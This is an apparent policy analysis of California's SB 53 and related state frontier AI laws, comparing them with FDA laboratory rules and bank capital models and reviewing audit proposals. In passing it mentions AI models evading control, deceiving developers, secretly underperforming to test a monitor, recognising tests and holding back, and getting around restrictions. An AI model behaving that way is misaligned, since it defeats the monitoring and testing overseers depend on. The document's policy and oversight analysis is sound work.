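SB 53, the California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose some of what their studies found. It lets each company decide how good those studies need to be, whereas the EU's code at least requires companies to test their models rigorously.

### What SB 53 requires

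SB 53 defines two tiers of AI developer, according to the text of the act in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is a company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, or has begun a training run of that size. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that matter for safety research apply only to large developers.

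The act addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition does not include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's code.

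A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting models from theft and managing the risks of internal use. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries with each new model, and encourages but does not require them to match industry best practice. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger security or public safety, as long as they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

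Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation.

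Only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking these rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion.

### Strict promises and vague ones

In the act's findings, the legislature wrote that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because some developers reported too little. The act makes reporting mandatory but barely standardises it, and it has no rule on how to run a study. The closest thing to a quality standard is whatever each company commits to in its own framework. Those commitments are legally binding, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI companies' staff.

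This can punish the more careful company. Suppose two companies each spend three weeks testing a new model for hacking ability. The first has promised six weeks of testing, ten attempts at each task and an outside evaluator. It makes the ten attempts and brings in the evaluator, but runs out of time and releases the model after three weeks. The second has promised "evaluations that we consider appropriate to the risk". It makes one attempt at each task and uses no outside evaluator. The first company has probably broken the law, while the second has probably complied despite much worse testing.

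The careful company could avoid the problem next year by replacing "six weeks" with "adequate time". It would have to publish a justification, but the act sets no standard for that justification.

A framework that left out any of the ten subjects would not comply. But a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and a short, noncommittal description may be enough. Such wording already matters in practice, since OpenAI relied on its framework's wording in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when SB 53 was in force.

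The ban on misleading statements partly addresses this problem. Suppose the company with the vague framework announced that its model "cannot meaningfully help hackers". Testing the model once on each task wouldn't support that claim. The act exempts good-faith statements only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. The Attorney General could use expert witnesses or published guidance on testing to argue that no reasonable tester would have made the claim.

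The act therefore has an indirect quality standard, but it applies to what companies claim, not how they test. A company can satisfy it by claiming less. For example, the statement "Our evaluations did not show that the model crossed our threshold" would be true regardless of how many attempts the company made.

Accurate but incomplete statements would be harder to challenge. A case based on Anthropic's public claim in August about the pace of its research would probably fail, and to bring it, the Attorney General would first have had to learn that the private version of the claim was less certain.

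A framework must also describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company whose framework commits it to a particular standard for running tests has to follow that standard, so a good standard could later become binding on many companies without a new law. For now there is little to adopt, because most guidance on running tests is voluntary or still in draft. A company could probably comply by writing that it considers such guidance where relevant.

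### What the frameworks promise

How much SB 53 requires of a company therefore depends on what the company has written in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, each with the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

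Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest of the twelve scores on each criterion would score 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
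| Identification: finding and modelling possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: tolerable risk and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they would gain less by copying thresholds, where even the best practices score poorly. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

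Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made each commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so the scores do not measure how well companies manage risk. A company may also do much more than it promises. The benchmark is demanding, and comes from an earlier proposal by their own organisation, SaferAI, for bringing practices from high-risk industries to AI. But SB 53 can enforce only what is written down, so counting commitments is the right way to assess what the law can enforce. Anthropic had the most commitments of the kind SaferAI looked for, so it may also have the most ways to break the law.

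Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation of a framework remains legally unclear, so it may be hard to tell when a company has committed one. A company that skipped ten promised tests, for instance, might have committed one violation or ten.

Companies can also change their promises without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. It counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, or something similar. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

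Companies failed to announce 64% of material changes (95% interval 59% to 69%) under the stricter of two tests, which requires them to explain what happened to the commitment. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the commitment, or its general type, is enough. Among the changes that Zhu could trace, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Under the stricter test, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

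These figures call for some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked its work. Repeated runs of the model agreed well with each other, but they could have shared the same mistakes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the 75%. The study was not designed to test whether fear of fines under SB 53 led anyone to weaken a framework.

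Companies vary a lot in how they report changes to their frameworks. For five revisions, Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every change to the text, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. SB 53 would now require a justification for a material change, but that justification might not mention every promise the company dropped. Zhu proposes that companies also have to list each change, which seems like little work for them and would save a regulator from comparing long documents line by line.

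Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose promise to publish changes closely follows SB 53's wording. According to Zhu, its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the site that hosts it, so the changelog is harder to check. A company with separate documents might also be able to put modest commitments in the framework it publishes for SB 53 and keep its more demanding ones in another policy, which the act might not oblige it to follow. The act's ban on misleading statements could still apply to what the company said about that policy.

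### Models in internal use

SB 53 requires a model report only when a company makes a model available to third parties for use, which doesn't include giving it to an outside evaluator. If a large developer uses a model only internally, the main thing it must send the state is a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

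SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company assesses such risks, but doesn't specify how often the company must assess them or which tests it must use. A company that promises few assessments will have little to summarise. The Office receives only the summary, and the act gives it no power to demand the full assessment or to test the model. The public sees neither the summary nor the full assessment, because these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

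Three months is also a long time at the current pace of development. A company that sent its summary on 1 January and began using a much more capable model on 2 January might not have to tell the state about the new risks until April. By then, the model could have spent three months doing research on its successor.

The act may not cover assessments of how much AI is speeding up that research, which was the subject of METR's main dispute with Anthropic. The definition of catastrophic risk lists kinds of harmful conduct, and faster research is not one of them. A company would have to explain how faster research might lead to one of the listed kinds, such as a model evading control, before the duty to send a summary would clearly apply.

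### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Three other states have passed laws with provisions on the same kind of developer. New York and Illinois follow California's approach closely, while Connecticut adopted only a small part of it.

| Law | In force from | Published safety framework | Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Required outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | 15 days | No |
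| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes, with more detail than in California | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (provisions on frontier developers) | 1 October 2026 | No | None | No |

Kodama and Chen describe the RAISE Act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53. The act's demand for more detail might reduce the advantage of a vague framework if it forces companies to make specific commitments, but describing a weak test in more detail would not make the test any stronger.

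Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. Most of it concerns other uses of AI, such as companion chatbots. The section on frontier developers in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports by 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. These provisions may help regulators hear about bad studies from the people who worked on them, but they do not directly improve the studies.

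Illinois is the only one of the four states to require outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called this requirement the law's most significant difference from those in California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. Each large developer will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

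The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would fix some of the weaknesses in METR's reviews of Anthropic. The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the company still chooses and pays the auditor. It can also redact the published report, and the Attorney General has a right only to a redacted copy.

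The larger limitation is that the audit checks only compliance. In the example of the two companies, an auditor would have to report the careful one for stopping after three weeks, but could pass the other without objecting to its single attempt at each task. An auditor might do more about misleading claims, because the Senate's text bans them in the same section that the audit covers.

Timing also limits what an annual audit can do. The leading companies release several models a year, so an auditor will often review tests of models that have been public for months.

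More states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share core elements with these laws, and reports that a possible federal bill also draws on them. Lawmakers who copy SB 53's structure will also copy its reliance on companies' own frameworks.

### Disclosure first, standards later

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards for these studies, and that disclosure is a way to find out. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing laws like SB 53. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, an early rule may entrench an ineffective policy, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own practices, because they hold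 much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better policy.

The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of experts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, for much the same reason. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and summaries, and another has moved to Anthropic.

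This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it works only if companies disclose what a standard-setter would need. For example, a regulator deciding how many attempts a hacking test should allow would want to know how scores change after one, five and twenty attempts. SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, which need not mention the number of attempts, so a regulator could collect these summaries for years and learn little about how to run a test.

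SB 53 also relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but nothing in the act lets it inspect a company's tests.

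Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 is enough either. They write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.

The act's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a gap. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death or injury from loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project during UK AISI's test apparently fits none of these, because it hurt nobody and the person it tried to deceive did not work for Anthropic. Yet researchers learned a great deal from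 the attack about the limits of pre-release testing, which is the kind of evidence the law is supposed to generate.

Newsom has since moved towards stronger rules. On 18 September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told officials to study a wider definition of incidents that would cover recent cases. It also asked them to consider placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and requiring independent checks of frameworks, model reports and risk assessments. Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that two other recent California laws on AI auditors do not require any developer to hire an auditor.

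The resulting recommendations came out two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for every AI company. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would cover models that they use only internally. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

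None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect at about the same time as the Illinois audits.

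Standards set by the state could stop a company from complying simply by promising very little. How much they improved companies' safety studies would depend on whether they covered how to run a test, including how much time and how many attempts it needs, or only what a framework must contain.

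## How drug regulators and bank supervisors dealt with company-run studies

Since the 1970s, US drug regulators have had rules on how companies run their own safety studies. Bank supervisors let large banks estimate their own risks, but limited how much a bank could gain from a favourable estimate. In both industries, regulators acted after finding that they could not accept the companies' work without checking it.

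### The scandal over animal studies

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of its safety, including animal studies that the company runs or pays for. In 1975, the FDA inspected a small number of laboratories, including those of the drug maker G.D. Searle. *Regulation of animal care and research*, an article on the rules that followed, reports that inspectors found careless experiments, badly trained staff, missing data and unreviewed data across the laboratories, as well as companies that had not checked the figures in reports on studies they had commissioned. Congress gave the FDA 600 new posts and $16 million to deal with the problem.

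Industrial Bio-Test, a private laboratory in Illinois, was the most notorious case. It had run about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all those done in private US laboratories, according to *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023). Its largest customer was the chemical company Monsanto, which hired it to test PCBs, chemicals then common in paints and electrical equipment. Animal caretakers reported that dead rats had been replaced with live ones without any record. A laboratory assistant testified that his supervisor, Paul Wright, had made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals.

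Monsanto influenced the results too. When a draft report described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked the laboratory to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and it did. Wright had worked for Monsanto before he joined the laboratory, and he later returned to the company. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses against Monsanto in lawsuits over PCBs, so they are not neutral, but much of their evidence comes from the company's own documents.

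In 1983, a federal court convicted Wright and two other former Bio-Test officials of fraud over studies of a different chemical. By then the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved some pesticides using the laboratory's data, and many of these products needed lengthy retesting, according to EPA (1983). The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* reported that the agency had found 801 of the laboratory's tests invalid. The agency gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so.

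Bio-Test was an outside laboratory, so its clients could truthfully say that someone else had tested their products. Outside testing did little good as long as the client chose the laboratory, paid it and could change its conclusions.

### How Good Laboratory Practice works

FDA responded with *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), a regulation known as GLP. It applies to animal and other laboratory safety studies that support an application to FDA. It does not cover trials on people or exploratory work on whether a substance might be useful.

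Each study needs a written protocol that sets out its aims, methods, planned statistics and precautions against bias. The company paying for the study approves the protocol, and a named scientist, the study director, signs and dates it. The laboratory can change the protocol later, but it must record the reason, and the study director must sign and date the change. If a laboratory planned to examine its rats after 24 months and switched to 18 when several fell ill, an inspector could see when it made the change. The study director is responsible for the whole study, including the report's interpretation of the results.

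A separate quality assurance unit checks the work. Its members can work for the same laboratory, but they must have no part in the studies they check. They inspect the work while it is under way, compare the final report with the raw data, and sign a statement that goes into the report. They also keep a master schedule of every such study at the laboratory.

Raw data means the original records needed to reconstruct the study. Staff who correct an entry must leave the old one legible and explain the change. Under these rules, a quality unit at Bio-Test should have noticed that no records supported the reported body weights. A determined fraudster could forge the records too, but would have to forge more of them and deceive more people.

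FDA can inspect the laboratory and copy its study records. The quality unit's own notes on problems are exempt, presumably so that its members will write frankly. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, FDA will not consider the study in support of an application, but the company may still have to submit the results, even if they are unfavorable.

The most severe penalty is disqualification. Before disqualifying a laboratory, FDA must find that it broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder action would not work. FDA then ignores any study the laboratory begins after disqualification, unless it reinstates the laboratory. It can also presume that earlier studies are unacceptable until the companies relying on them show otherwise, and products already on sale can lose their approval. Companies therefore have a strong reason to avoid careless laboratories.

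EPA adopted similar standards for pesticides and toxic substances in 1983. The rules also spread abroad through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to RQA's *Global Acceptance of Good Laboratory Practice in the 1980s*, an OECD expert group set up in 1978 based its principles on FDA's. Under the OECD's system for mutual acceptance of data, regulators in one member country accept a safety study from another if the laboratory followed GLP and the OECD's test guidelines. Companies therefore do not have to repeat an animal study for each country, but each regulator has to trust the others' inspectors.

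### What the inspections found

By the end of its 1982 fiscal year, FDA had evaluated reports on 710 inspections. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) reported that 72% of the inspections showed few or no substantial departures from the rules, 23% showed minor to significant ones that laboratories could correct voluntarily, and 4% showed major ones. FDA concluded that the problems of the 1970s had been "the exception rather than the rule" and proposed to relax some requirements, for example by giving quality units more freedom to decide which parts of a study to inspect.

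These figures are encouraging, but they combine inspections from before and after the rules took effect, so they do not show how much the rules improved laboratories' work. What qualifies as an "exception" also depends on whether one counts laboratories or studies. FDA's inventory listed 475 laboratories, and a single one could be as large as Bio-Test. The AI industry is far more concentrated, so one careless developer could produce a large share of the evidence regulators rely on.

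GLP may not have ended fraud either. In a 2020 open letter, ENSSER, a group of scientists, alleged fraud at GLP-certified laboratories.

### Good records of a bad study

The main criticism of GLP is that it ensures honest records but not good study design. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) made this criticism using the case of bisphenol A, a chemical that mimics the hormone estrogen. US and European regulators had declared it safe at current exposure levels. The regulators gave special weight to two industry-funded studies that followed GLP, and much less to hundreds of government-funded studies that did not, many of which had found harm at low doses.

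Myers and colleagues argued that several GLP studies could not have detected the harm. These flaws could exist even in studies with perfect records. Two of the studies included a positive control, a substance already known to cause the effect being tested for. The control, a potent estrogenic drug, had no effect on any outcome. This means the experiments failed, and their finding that bisphenol A had no effect either is worthless. Another study used a strain of rat that responded to a synthetic estrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill.

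Five people from industry associations replied in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009), agreeing that GLP should not be the only criterion for accepting a study but arguing that regulators were right to give GLP studies more weight. Industry's safety studies use internationally agreed test methods. Many laboratories have tried out most of these methods on the same problem, so the methods' sensitivity is well understood. Regulators can also examine the raw data from a GLP study, whereas a journal's reviewers normally see only a summary. Rochelle Tyl, whose own study Myers and colleagues had criticised, went further, arguing in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that GLP itself requires laboratories to verify that a study's design is valid.

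Becker and colleagues have a good point about raw data. But their defence of study design rests more on the test guidelines than on GLP, so it is only as good as those guidelines. Myers and colleagues noted that in 1996 Congress ordered new tests for hormone-like chemicals by 2000, and that regulators were still not using them in 2008. A laboratory could therefore follow an official method perfectly for years after scientists had found a better one.

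Positive controls would also be useful in AI tests. OpenAI in effect ran one when it told Astra to secretly underperform to test whether its monitor would detect it.

### Banks' own risk models

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Riskier assets require more capital. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has long let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk, with their supervisors' approval. A bank knows its assets better than its supervisor does, but it profits from a low estimate, because it can then lend more with the same capital.

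Supervisors could not easily tell whether a bank with a low risk estimate had safer assets or a more generous model. In 2013, the Basel Committee published exercises in which banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolios. The estimates differed considerably, and because the assets were identical, the differences had to come from the banks' methods and their supervisors' rules.

Later Basel rules added an "output floor", which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own model. The bank also calculates the requirement with a standard formula, and its model can reduce the total only to a set percentage of that result. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula requires $100 million and the floor is 70%. A bank whose model gives $80 million can use that figure, but one whose model gives $50 million must still hold $70 million. Banks therefore gain nothing from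 pushing their estimates below the floor.

The floor limits the harm from a bad self-assessment without anyone having to prove the assessment was bad, but it does not make the model more accurate. If the second bank really needs $90 million, it is still $20 million short, and if it needs only $50 million, it has to hold capital it doesn't need.

Bank supervisors also have far more people and information than AI regulators do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter. Pour Demain recommended 160 people for the EU's supervision of general-purpose AI. There are many more banks than leading AI developers, but the gap is still large. Even with these resources, supervisors missed risks before the 2008 crisis, when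 financial stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell warn that AI red-teaming could similarly miss dangers that nobody has imagined.

### What AI regulators could borrow

AI policy researchers have often compared AI with the products the FDA regulates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) used interviews with 20 experts to compare general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and recommended that regulators approve such models before release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more cautious about requiring approval for general-purpose models, and suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide for them. But it argued that record-keeping rules like the FDA's would make AI companies more accountable internally and easier to investigate. The detailed comparisons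 with GLP and the Basel rules below do not come from these works.

Most of GLP's main rules have a plausible equivalent for AI tests.

| GLP rule | Possible rule for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Signed protocol | Fix the threshold, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals before seeing a score, and explain any later change |
| Study director | Name one person who answers for the test and its interpretation |
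| Quality assurance unit | Have staff from outside the testing team compare the write-up with the transcripts |
| Master schedule | List every safety test of a model, including abandoned ones |
| Raw data | Keep the transcripts, the code and the exact version of the model |
| No credit without inspection | Let the regulator ignore a reassuring result that it cannot inspect |

The protocol would fill a gap in the EU's code, which does not require companies to settle these points before a test. A quality unit might have caught the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no".

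The master schedule may be the most valuable of these, because a company can mislead a regulator just by choosing which results to report. Suppose it runs a dangerous-capability test in five equally good ways, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. If it reports only the lowest score, the published figure will be about 4.7 points too low on average, even though the company did get that score. A regulator with the master schedule could ask for the other four scores.

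GLP's exemption for exploratory work could also be useful. Researchers who are just looking for new problems could work without a protocol, but any test that supported a release decision would need one. A company might call a test exploratory after it went badly, so it should have to classify each test in advance.

AI regulators could adapt banking's common test portfolio into an inter-laboratory comparison. They could also set minimum safeguards that apply whatever a company's own studies find. For example, a regulator could require basic biology filters on any model that beat experts on a standard virology test. A company with evidence that its model did not help novices in a real laboratory could drop its additional safeguards but not the filters. SB 53 already works a little like this, because its computing threshold applies whether or not a company thinks its model is dangerous. The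 drawback of requiring filters this way is that they would also cover some harmless models and get in the way of legitimate biologists.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA's threat to ignore a study works because a company needs the agency's permission to sell a drug. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's power to set rules for testing depends heavily on this veto. They cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had committed to. AI companies do not need approval before releasing a model in the EU or California, so a regulator could not stop a release just by disregarding a study. The EU's AI Office would have to argue that, without the study, the company had failed its duty to evaluate the model.

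AI test methods also change much faster than those for chemicals. A two-year rat study can follow a method that laboratories spent years validating, while an AI benchmark may be out of date within months. Regulators therefore can't yet rely on test guidelines to take care of study design for AI, because no stable set exists. If they adopted GLP's record-keeping alone, they might repeat the dispute over bisphenol A and give the most weight to tests with excellent paperwork and little chance of finding a problem. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise with chemicals.

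The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no agreed measure of harm. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, for example, and have established ways to measure it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet list the possible harms from advanced AI, let alone assign probabilities to them, though they think this could change.

Banks measure harm in money and can check many of their predictions against what happens. If a bank's model predicts that trading losses will exceed $10 million on 1% of days, the bank should have two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. If it has ten, the model is almost certainly wrong, because if the model were correct, a year with ten or more would occur less than once in 1,000 years.

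A company's estimate of catastrophic risk is much harder to check. Suppose it puts the chance of its models causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year, when the true figure is 1 in 50. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe would be 82%, compared with 99% if the company were right, so a decade without one would hardly help a regulator tell which figure was correct. A floor would be difficult to set for the same reason. Regulators could base one on something measurable, such as a test score or computing power, but they would be guessing how closely it tracked the danger.

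## Proposals for independent audits of safety claims

AI regulators have nothing like the FDA's corps of laboratory inspectors. Private auditors could do some of the inspecting, much as accountants check company finances. The most detailed plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026.

### What an auditor would examine

The auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit could cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

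Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff or a single customer uses. It may loosen a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once software lets it take many actions in a row. And the filters on the public product don't help if a thief copies the model and runs it without them.

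Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and its decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal undisclosed training runs, and interviews can reveal that staff skip steps the written policy requires. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Findings would lapse when something they depended on changed, such as the model or its filters.

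### The four assurance levels

How far anyone can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw and what it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Remote testing of several versions of a model, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; differences between documents and practice |
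| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken procedures | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
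| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. At level 3, it mostly drops that assumption. Level 4 is meant to satisfy even someone who expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

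### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help.

A level 1 auditor might spend three weeks giving the model hacking tasks with its filters off. If the model breaks in, the claim is false. If the model fails, the auditor can report only that they found no evidence of the ability in three weeks. The model might have succeeded with better tools, or it might have recognised the test and held back. Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need deeper access to deal with models that recognise tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but UK AISI's difficulty interpreting the newer Claude models' good behaviour supports the argument.

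A level 2 auditor could also rerun some of the company's own tests, read the logs and check that the model tested was the one on sale. The auditor might discover that the company had run the hacking test three times and published the lowest score. The chance of catching misreported results depends on which tests the auditor reruns. If the company ran 40 tests and misreported four, an auditor who reran ten at random would have a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the company misreported only the hacking test, the chance would fall to 25%, unless the auditor chose that test deliberately.

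The claim could also be true of the model on sale while the company's staff used a secret version with extra training in hacking. A level 2 auditor could not sample that version without knowing it existed. At level 3, the auditor would compare the company's computing power with its declared uses, and would probably notice a large undeclared training run. If the company had also falsified those records, the auditor would need the hardware checks and surprise inspections of level 4 to detect it.

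### Why start with levels 1 and 2

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. The second group might include, for example, any company that was within three months of the state of the art during the previous year.

They chose these levels partly for feasibility. Level 1 matches the best outside assessments of the time, although some other professions would not count it as an audit. They expected level 2 to be possible by about mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. Levels 3 and 4 needed tools that did not yet exist, and might be ready in 2027 at the earliest. Level 2 matters for the leading companies because level 1 relies heavily on the company's word and reveals little beyond the model under test.

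Money should not be the main obstacle to independent audits, because a $1 million audit would add less than 1% to the expense of developing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Current practice is still patchy. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of level 2, but it covered only one question and used the company's own test scores. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators more typically get limited access and information, and little time.

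The recommendation also leaves a serious gap, because a company willing to deceive its auditor, the kind regulators most need to catch, has a good chance of passing at either level.

### Assessors inside the company

An auditor who works in the company's offices may notice things that nobody would have thought to send to an outsider. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock and colleagues set out how this could work. The assessors would have roughly the same access as employees who do similar work. The company could refuse a request for information only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the assessors.

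Charnock and colleagues propose that independent assessors first examine whether an AI company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its own AI agents, whether those agents can get around the restrictions on them, and whether models behave as intended throughout development. The assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad, and the assessors would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

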